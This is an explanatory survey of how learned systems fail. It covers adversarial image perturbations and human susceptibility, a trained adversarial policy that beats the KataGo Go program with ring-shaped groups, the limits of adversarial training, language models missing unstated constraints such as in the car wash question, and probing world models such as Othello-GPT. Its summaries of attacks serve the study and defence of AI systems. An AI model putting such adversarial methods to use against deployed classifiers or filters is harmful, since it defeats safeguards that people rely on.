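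Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, asks whether the patterns that predict labels are real properties of objects that human perception misses, or artefacts of the networks' own processing. A lens flare is a similar artefact. It reliably indicates a bright light near the camera's view, but its shape comes from the lens, not from anything in the scene. The experiment with strange labels can't separate the two possibilities, because an artefact that arose in every deep network would also predict labels and pass from one network to another. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to learn from a network's successes, such as a biologist who wants to know what a classifier has found in her images. In an earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner also asks whether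 we would use these features in our own categories if we could recognise them.

### Are people immune?

The altered panda seems alien because a person sees only a panda. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such changes affect people. They reasoned that a change that misleads many networks might also mislead a person, so they designed alterations to mislead ten networks at once, first blurring the pictures roughly as the eye does. The alterations were visible, changing brightness by up to 32 steps out of 255. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by noise patterns, and chose between two answers: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

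As a control, the researchers added the same alteration upside down. This distorts a picture just as much but changed fewer than 1.5% of the predictions of two test networks. Most people were tested on more than one pair of classes, which gave 91 comparisons. In 61 of these, the person was less accurate with the alteration the right way up than upside down. In another task, both available answers were wrong. For example, people saw an aeroplane and had to choose between cat and dog. More than half the time, they chose the answer that the alteration favoured. With unlimited time, however, people generally still saw what the original photograph showed.

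Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people as long as they liked, told them that a machine had labelled some strange pictures, and asked them to guess the label. The first experiment used 48 patterns that meant nothing in particular to people but that AlexNet had classified as things like bagels and pinwheels. When people chose between the machine's label and a random one from the other pictures, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they chose from all 48 labels, the machine's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the pictures, compared with 10.4% by chance.

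Zhou and Firestone suggest that the machines may be less strange than they look. A person can see that a snakeskin shoe looks like a snake without thinking that it is one, but a classifier has to choose from its list of labels and cannot express the difference. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) offers a simpler possible explanation for their results, attributing much of the agreement between people and machines to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. An orange-yellow blob, for example, suggests "bagel" more than most of the other labels. When the paper's experiments controlled for the choice of pictures, answer options and other details of the design, agreement fell to near chance.

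A later study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), dealt with several of these problems by using subtler changes. Participants could look at two versions of the same photograph for as long as they wanted. One might be an omelette altered to make networks answer "cat", and the other the same omelette altered towards another class. Participants had to say which looked more like a cat. Neither did, so they could not answer from the omelette itself. With changes of at most 2 brightness steps, people chose the version altered towards the named class 52% of the time. The effect was statistically reliable across 389 participants and grew with larger changes. A network not used to make the alterations chose that version 85.3% of the time.

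People are therefore not immune, but an effect of 2 percentage points above chance is much smaller than one of 35. It appears only when people must choose between near-identical pictures, and nobody in the study mistook an omelette for a cat. Part of the gap may come from the limits of eyesight and display equipment. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the panda's alteration was too small for an ordinary image file to store. No viewer could therefore have seen it on a screen. To that extent, the comparison shows little about how people recognise animals.

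Adversarial examples are pairs of inputs that look alike to people but that a network treats differently. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied the reverse case. A model metamer is an input built to produce the same internal activity in a network as a natural picture or sound, even if a person would find the two quite different. They found that networks and people ignore different changes. Training a network to ignore tiny changes would not by itself remove that difference, since the network could still treat two very different pictures as the same.

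### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

Learned systems also fail at the board game Go, where poor eyesight can't be the cause because every move is in plain view. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learns by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

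Amateurs could beat the opponent, yet it could beat KataGo, which is far stronger than they are. It won by getting KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring, which KataGo then failed to save from capture. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

This was the second weakness that Wang and colleagues found. Their first opponent had got KataGo, when it played without search, to pass too early and end the game. They fixed that with a hard-coded rule about passing, but the fix left the weakness with ring-shaped groups in place, and the next round of training produced the attack on it.

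Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three broader defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions with these rings. The retrained networks never lost to the original opponent. But after further training, new opponents again used ring-shaped groups to win 65% of games against the strongest network from December 2023 and 56% against one from May 2024. Another opponent beat the December network in 91% of games by getting it to give away two stones for no good reason, although this worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

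The second defence repeated the cycle of attack and retraining nine times. The resulting network beat all earlier opponents but lost 42% of games to the latest one, even when the network searched very deeply. A fresh opponent, trained with less than 5% of the network's computation, won 81% of games when the network searched less deeply. For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that compares all parts of the board directly. The new network had the same weakness.

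The defences stopped known attacks and made the deepest-searching versions harder to beat, but they did not produce a general grasp of ring-shaped groups. The variations that defeated the retrained networks look minor to people, who can defend against all of them about equally easily. Since changing the network's design didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program trained only by playing itself may learn a way of judging whether groups are safe that works in nearly all its own games but fails on rings.

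### What adversarial training buys and costs

Most of these defences are forms of adversarial training, which puts altered inputs into the training data with their correct labels. Ordinary training keeps the average penalty low on the examples as they are. Adversarial training aims instead to keep

E[max ℓ(f(X + δ), Y)]

low, where the maximum is over every small change δ that the developer wants the model to withstand. In practice, the procedure repeatedly looks for a harmful change to each example and then adjusts the model to get the altered example right.

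Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut one type of network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits. But when the adversarially trained network got an altered digit wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

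Training a network to resist these changes takes more computation, because every round has to include a search for harmful changes. It can also make the network less accurate, if the network gives up invisible patterns that help to predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues show that this trade-off occurs in a simple mathematical model, but they also describe a similar case in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and ordinary training fails to find it. How much accuracy a network has to give up to become robust therefore depends on the data.

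They also found that changing the training data can make a network somewhat more robust. Using a network that had already gone through adversarial training, they rebuilt each training picture so that it mainly contained the features that network relied on. A new network given only ordinary training on these pictures had good accuracy and was fairly robust. The method still requires adversarial training for the first network.

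Another limit is that the developer has to choose which changes to train against. A network that withstands small shifts in brightness may still fail when someone rotates the picture or puts a patterned sticker in the corner. Similarly, Buckner writes that removing noise from a picture or rotating it could undo some of the early attacks, such as the one on the panda, but researchers soon found attacks that still worked after these changes.

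Image classifiers still have this weakness in 2026. Larger training sets help, according to work that Veerabadran and colleagues cite, and so does training one network on several tasks. But *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) presents vulnerability as normal for convolutional networks, and researchers still disagree about its causes. Multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text, receive the same long lists of pixel values, so many small changes could add up in them too. Rewarding correct answers about ordinary pictures does not directly prevent this.

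To find out how vulnerable a particular multimodal model is, someone has to attack it deliberately, preferably someone who knows the defence and can adapt to it. The risk is smaller in everyday use, because harmful combinations of tiny changes are very unlikely to arise by chance. It is greatest where someone gains from a wrong answer, as with a filter for banned images or a scanner for airport baggage.

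## Unstated facts that people supply and models miss

Models can fail on ordinary requests because the requests leave out relevant facts, as well as on adversarial examples, where someone has added something to the input. For example, a person who asks for the best way to get a sofa home doesn't mention that sofas are heavy or that the shop has to be open. Each of these is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that must hold for an action to achieve its goal. People usually supply such conditions without noticing.

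### Early attempts to give machines common sense

AI researchers met this problem long before machine learning became dominant. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) tried to describe everyday actions in formal logic. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. A programmer might have to write one such statement for each pairing of an action with a fact that could change, or 100,000 statements for 100 actions and 1,000 facts. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

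Logicians later found compact ways to say that an action changes only the things they list. In later work, McCarthy described a related difficulty that was harder to handle, which he called the qualification problem. Rowing across a river requires oars, rowlocks that fit them, a boat that doesn't leak, and other conditions, with no obvious end to the list.

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Over several decades its staff entered millions of statements in a formal language so that software could draw conclusions from them. Cyc had some commercial uses but did not give AI systems general common sense. Much everyday knowledge holds only in certain circumstances, and trying to list those circumstances raises the qualification problem again.

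Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed a test of common sense in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy if the last word is "big" and the suitcase if the last word is "small". Grammar doesn't show which one is meant, and the test's designers tried to choose sentences that a program couldn't resolve by counting which words occur together. A program that always picks the trophy gets half the sentences right but no complete pair.

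In 2019, researchers nevertheless got a language model to answer about 90% of the original set correctly, by taking a model trained on general text and training it further on tens of thousands of similar puzzles. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis, Morgenstern and three colleagues conceded that machines had beaten the test, but not that they had common sense. A system can learn to resolve pronouns from patterns in a vast amount of text, and systems that beat the test still made elementary mistakes about everyday life.

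### The car wash question

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. "Should I walk or drive?" he asked. All four recommended walking. The sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models with no other instructions. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times, and only five got it right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Fifteen were right some of the time, and 33 never were. With only ten runs, a model that is right 75% of the time would still get a perfect score in about 6% of such tests.

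The usual reasons given for the wrong answer were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some right answers came with reasoning that was no better. In the single run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories, people replace those calories with food, and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time.

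Many people also get the question wrong. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments online, put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly said "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better, and GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, did about as well. Hasty tapping probably explains some of the human errors. But random taps are right half the time, so 57% of the participants would have had to answer at random to produce all of them. The human score also combines single answers from many people, some of whom may be reliable and others not, whereas GPT-5's score comes from one system that was asked the same question ten times and gave different answers.

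### Is the question ambiguous?

Some people blamed the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The wording doesn't say where the car is. It might already be at the car wash, or its owner might only want to look at the queue. Wunderlich's format also didn't allow clarifying questions.

Ambiguity about where the car is explains some of the failures, but not most of them. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a distance of 100 metres. Given the question alone, the model recommended driving in none of 20 runs. In another 20 runs, the instructions added that the user was at home and that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, and the model recommended driving in six.

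The model's explanations also count against the objection. In Jo's study, about 70% of the failed answers treated the question as one about distance and did not address what had to be at the destination. About 10% included the fact that the car had to be there but still recommended walking. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Opus 4.5 similarly suggested that the user walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself in 95% of the runs with no added instructions. That is a leading question, so the correction shows only that the model could use the fact once someone had pointed it out.

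A model can also respond to an unclear request by asking what the user means. Two IBM scientists, Chris Hay and Marina Danilevsky, told IBM that constant questions would annoy people, although Danilevsky added that people also get angry when a model jumps to conclusions. The useful skill is to ask only when something important is missing. Scale Labs tests AI agents for this skill with HiL-Bench. The leading system, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 79.67, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 65.32. A model has little need to ask about the car wash question, because one reading makes far more sense than the others.

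Hay also said that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" (working through the problem in writing before answering) switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly support this. Grok-4-1 got eight out of ten right with thinking on and none with it off. But two other thinking models did badly, with Sonar Reasoning Pro getting none right and Kimi K2 Thinking two, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, got all ten.

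Danilevsky thought the question no longer works as a test, because it is widely posted on Reddit and models have learned it. A right answer to the original question is therefore weak evidence now, and researchers need new questions with the same structure.

### How distance competes with the constraint

A model can answer a new question correctly without using the unstated fact that the answer depends on. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash to get a car washed, it may say "drive" because the car has to be there, or because driving is usually the safe answer to walk-or-drive questions. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by removing the need for the car. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk, so if a model still says "drive", its original answer probably wasn't based on the need to have the car there.

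They began with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that researchers can read off the exact probability of each possible answer. For every prompt they calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a trip to the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, s should start above zero and fall below it as the walk becomes too long. For the car wash, it should be below zero at every distance. If a model treated the car's presence as a strict condition, the distance would make no difference and the car wash curve would be flat.

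None of the seven curves was flat. Each had much the same shape as the same model's coffee curve, but was lower. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a typical case, s was 8.4 for coffee 10 metres away, or odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking. For a car wash at the same distance, s was 4.9. Mentioning the car cut the odds by a factor of 33, but they still favoured walking by about 130 to 1. The odds first favoured driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for coffee.

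The same happened with trips to fill the tank and to replace a flat tyre. In all 21 combinations of model and errand, the correlation with the coffee curve was at least 0.80. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint affects the decision but does not determine it. Walking becomes less attractive as the distance grows, and the constraint reduces its appeal by a roughly fixed amount. The model's answer depends on whether the appeal of walking at a given distance is larger than that amount.

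OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that preferred driving for all six wordings of the car wash question. Its preference for driving also rose with distance. But it favoured walking by only about 2.5 to 1 even for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer for the car wash. Li and colleagues interpret this as being right for the wrong reason. That may be too harsh. The influence of distance matters only when it changes the answer, and the model preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. A person might also feel more certain about driving when the car wash is far away.

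These measurements capture a model's immediate preference, because the researchers read the probabilities before the model had written anything. In Wunderlich's test, where it also had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" only once in ten runs. Li and colleagues also varied the price at a cheaper shop that didn't offer the service the user needed. The curves again had similar shapes, but this time the constraint produced a shift large enough for five of six models to choose correctly at every price.

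### The same question with and without the constraint

To test more models, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios that each come in two versions. A hidden constraint applies in the active version, and a small edit removes it in the removed version. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the sensible choice, because a person can carry a lamp. The two versions differ in length by at most two words.

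To exclude ambiguous scenarios, five people judged each version, and a scenario stayed in only if at least four agreed on the better action in both versions. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. One rejected scenario assumed that a jewellery shop wouldn't replace a watch battery, when many do. In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times by choosing between two labelled options.

The main score is selectivity:

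S = P(constrained action when the constraint applies) − P(same action when it does not)

The "constrained action" is the one the constraint requires, such as driving to the car wash. A perfect model always chooses it when the constraint is active and never when the constraint is removed, so S = 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always chooses to drive scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that chooses at random.

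Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action every time the constraint applied, and 18% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity, the difference between these two rates, was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The human raters' selectivity was 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867.

| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity S | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.82–0.92 |
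| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.74–0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.52–0.70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.31–0.51 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | not given |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly above the human raters, and the other nine models scored below them. The human score is probably too high because the same ratings were used to choose the scenarios, so any scenario that confused the raters was removed and could not lower their score. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6, have intervals that contain the human score, so the evidence doesn't clearly show that they score below people. The gaps for GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout are too large to explain this way.

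An ordinary benchmark asks only the active questions, so it would give Claude Opus 4.6 a perfect score and rank it first among the ten. On selectivity it comes fourth. To put the two kinds of score on the same scale, Li and colleagues average a model's accuracy on the active and removed versions, which equals (1 + S)/2. Then

active accuracy − paired accuracy = ½ × (rate of false alarms − rate of misses).

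A model makes a false alarm when it acts on a constraint that doesn't exist, and a miss when it overlooks a real one. Ordinary accuracy therefore makes any model with more false alarms than misses look better than it is, and all ten models had more false alarms. The difference was 9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11 for GPT-5.4.

Selectivity weights the two errors equally, but in practice one is often worse. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, whereas someone who walks to have a car washed doesn't get it washed. A developer might reasonably accept some false alarms to avoid misses, but she would need to know how many she was accepting, and she can't learn that from active questions alone.

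The models raised false alarms at similar rates for every kind of constraint, but their misses were concentrated in one kind, where something has to be present at the destination. The table combines CORE-100 with HOB, an earlier and larger test by the same researchers, in which 14 models answered 142 questions with active constraints.

| Type of constraint | Example | Right on HOB | Right on CORE-100, constraint applies | False alarms on CORE-100 |
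|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre can't be driven | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% |

Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose "drive" only 46% of the time. Across all the presence scenarios, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of its answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. So if models have learned the answer to the viral question, as Danilevsky said, many of them do not apply it to tyres. Only 16 of the 100 scenarios involve presence, and Li and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, but models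 show the same weakness on HOB.

Models also do better when the distracting detail is weaker. HOB includes 19 scenarios in which the detail comes in a strong, a medium and a weak form, such as a car wash 50 metres away, ten minutes' walk away or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong form to 76.1% with the medium and 84.3% with the weak, which matches the curves for the open-weight models.

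### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model that overlooks a constraint may not know the relevant fact, or may know it and not use it. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a clause that stated the prerequisite, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on active questions rose from 80% to 97%, which eliminated more than 80% of its errors. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the couch's grey cover, made almost no difference. In Jo's study, mentioning the car in the driveway removed only 30% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors. The couch clause gives the reason walking won't work, but a model told about the car in the driveway still has to infer that walking won't work.

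Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call the problem "salience bias", meaning that conspicuous details distract models from unstated requirements. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that cannot work as described, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. To pass, a model must point out that the request is impossible and not produce a plan.

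Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 54.8% of the traps. On average, models did worse when a request contained more numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came first on CORE-100, avoided only 14.4%. The two results are compatible because CORE-100 offers two options, one of which is right, while SaliTrap requires a model to reject the request without any hint that rejection is possible. Wu and colleagues also kept only items that a strong model had failed during construction, and rewrote the ones it had spotted too easily. They say the benchmark exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

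In many failures, the model mentioned the problem and then carried out the request anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, did this on 44.0% of all items. Wu and colleagues say that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap, but their calculation leaves out the 27.1% of items on which it recognised the trap and refused. Including those items lowers the figure to roughly 60%, which is still high.

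They then returned to such cases and asked four models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. The models gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but the task suppresses it. This conclusion is safe for these cases but unsurprising, because the models had already mentioned the problem. The experiment provides less evidence about failures in which a model never mentioned the problem.

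*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (August 2026) makes a similar claim in stronger terms, describing the failures as a "routing" problem in which a model has the knowledge but does not apply it to the decision. Behaviour alone can make this explanation plausible, but confirming it takes evidence from inside the model.

### Prompts that seem to help

If a model has the relevant knowledge, a better prompt might get the model to use it. Jo's most successful single addition to the prompt was STAR, a method for answering job interview questions, which made the model write down the situation, task, action and result before giving its advice. With STAR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17, and in terms of the person in the three failures. Adding the facts about the parked car raised the result to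 19 of 20.

The improvement mostly disappeared when the instructions were part of a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, used the same ten-line prompt with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 100 right answers out of 100. Jo then tested the STAR instructions within the prompt for a working interview-coaching product, which had more than 60 lines of instructions. The model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. Jo attributes the failures to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer before reasoning. In a separate test, it opened with "Short answer: Walk", then worked out that the car had to be there, and finally recommended driving. Jo's explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test the effects of prompt length and answer order separately.

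Jo's studies also used a single question, to which the right answer was always "drive", so they cannot show whether STAR made the model better at detecting constraints or just more likely to answer "drive". Li and colleagues checked for this with three general prompts on four models. One prompt told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions that the goal required, and the third, which resembles STAR, to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by more than chance could explain, and the gain was 0.041. Most of these models already detected nearly every active constraint, so they had little room to improve in that respect, and the prompts might help weaker models more.

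A fourth prompt, which told models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable, clearly made performance worse. DeepSeek R1's false alarms rose by 31 percentage points, but its accuracy on active questions hardly changed, so a benchmark with only active questions would have shown almost no effect.

A higher average can also hide harm. On HOB, telling Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions raised the share of all 500 questions it got right every time from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the questions with a hidden constraint, which the prompt was supposed to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall gain came from questions whose constraint the researchers had removed.

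Wu and colleagues report much more encouraging results from three short instructions, each of which made both models they tested avoid more traps. The best one told the model to check first whether the task was feasible. But every item in SaliTrap contains a trap, so a model that rejected every request as impossible, with a fitting explanation, would get full marks. A test of whether the instructions improved judgment would also need similar requests that can be carried out.

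The same confusion can affect AI systems that grade other systems' answers. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to grade responses to CORE-100. When they gave it the constraint from the active version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the removed versions as wrong. It made no errors when they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response.

### Scores on trick questions

Collections of trick questions give a broader but less controlled measure. *BrainBench* (2026) has 100 questions in 20 categories. The best of eight models got 80.3% right, and average accuracy in the hardest categories was 40%. *BrainBench* describes its questions as trivially easy for people. The car wash question also looked trivially easy, but more than a quarter of 10,000 people chose "walk".

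SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and deliberately misleading wording. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. When the test came out, the best of 13 models, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%, and in June 2026 Doroshenko listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 81.9%.

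The title of SimpleBench's page is now out of date. Tabbit's summary of the leaderboard, which includes models from September 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. The best models have therefore caught up with the human average, but it's too early to say they have passed it. The nine people answered 25 questions each, or 225 in all, so their average has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, even if all nine were equally good.

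A model that has learned to treat questions as tricks will do better on a test where nearly every question is one, like the car wash question, but it may then treat ordinary requests as tricks too. The SimpleBench scores of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra don't show how often either model would tell someone to drive 50 metres for a gift card, and Li and colleagues didn't include them among the ten models they tested on CORE-100.

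## What models represent inside

A learned system's right answers may come from a world model, which is an internal representation of how a domain works that supports correct predictions in new situations, or from many local rules that each cover a few cases. Suppose one taxi driver has memorised a thousand routes and another has a map of the city in her head. When roadworks close a street, the driver with the map can find a way round, while the other may have no route that fits. The drivers differ in much the same way as the imaginary programs LOOK-UP, which predicted falls from a table, and EQUATION, which used a formula.

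In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of evidence that can help to tell the two apart. Behavioural evidence comes from testing the model from outside, for instance with a detour. Representational evidence shows what information is in the model's activations, the numbers its units pass on while it processes an input. Mechanistic evidence comes from changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes to match. This is the strongest kind, because a model can contain information it never uses. Some models seemed to contain the fact that the car had to be at the car wash without using it. Mechanistic evidence is also scarce, since outside researchers can't see the activations of most leading systems and mostly study small models and narrow tasks instead.

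### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can change squares some distance away, so a list of the moves so far doesn't directly show what is on the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training data did not include the rules or the board, or show that squares B4 and C4 are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorised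 games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues then used probes to look for the board inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's activations, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. Because a powerful probe might work out the board itself from traces of the moves, they trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network. It misclassified about 25% of squares, so the trained model must have done most of the computation needed to work out the board.

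Simpler probes, which can only add up weighted activations, did badly at first. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why. The model doesn't record discs as black or white, but as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If +1 also stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

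colour = m × t.

Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Simple probes, which take weighted sums of the model's internal activations, were right about 75.0% of squares when they looked for "black", "white" or "empty". They were right about 99.6% when they looked for "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. A piece's colour depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two variables gives the colour in all four combinations. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers were looking for the wrong variable.

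*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to finding two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches a game in progress. Moving a seed and seeing what happens would show whether the grid matters. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did the equivalent by altering the activations in the middle of a game until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, then letting the model continue. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's top N predictions, counting each legal move missed and each illegal move included. The average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the alteration. For boards that no legal game could produce, and which therefore can't have appeared in training, the average was 0.06. Nanda and colleagues did about as well (0.10) by adding a single fixed pattern to the activations at each layer.

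These edits are good evidence that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to choose its moves, but they don't show that it uses nothing else. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the model often identified all the legal moves earlier in its processing than it identified the complete board. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares become legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors. A single network can evidently contain both a world model and simpler rules that bypass it.

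The result has been reported in several networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board's layout. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier work that found a representation of the board even in a single-layer network. Freeborn uses Othello-GPT as an example of understanding as he defines it, because fixed conventions connect each word in its vocabulary to a square and its internal representation of the board supports reliable predictions.

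Models trained on ordinary text also contain some structure of this kind. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study that read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from the activations of Llama-2. In another study, text-only models arranged colour words in a pattern that resembles human colour perception. Both studies show that the information is present, but unlike the Othello experiments, they don't show whether the model uses it, for example whether it uses a city's coordinates to answer a question about distance.

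### Taxi routes with detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), a study led by Keyon Vafa, applied the detour test to models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when the researchers inserted valid but unlikely detours. The researchers also drew the street map implied by the models' predictions and found it full of impossible streets and flyovers.

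The researchers also checked whether the models treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination can continue in the same ways, even if they arrived by different routes, so a model with a true map should allow the same continuations for both. A model trained on random walks through the city scored 100% when they compared only the next turn, and 50% when they compared longer continuations. Good next-turn predictions can therefore hide inconsistencies that appear only over several turns.

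The same study tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and the other on championship games between people. When the researchers replaced the model's move with another legal one, the first version still produced almost perfect games. The second failed immediately, although Li, Hopkins and colleagues had been able to read about 90% of the squares correctly from its activations. Being able to read the board from a model's activations does not guarantee that the model can keep track of an unusual game.

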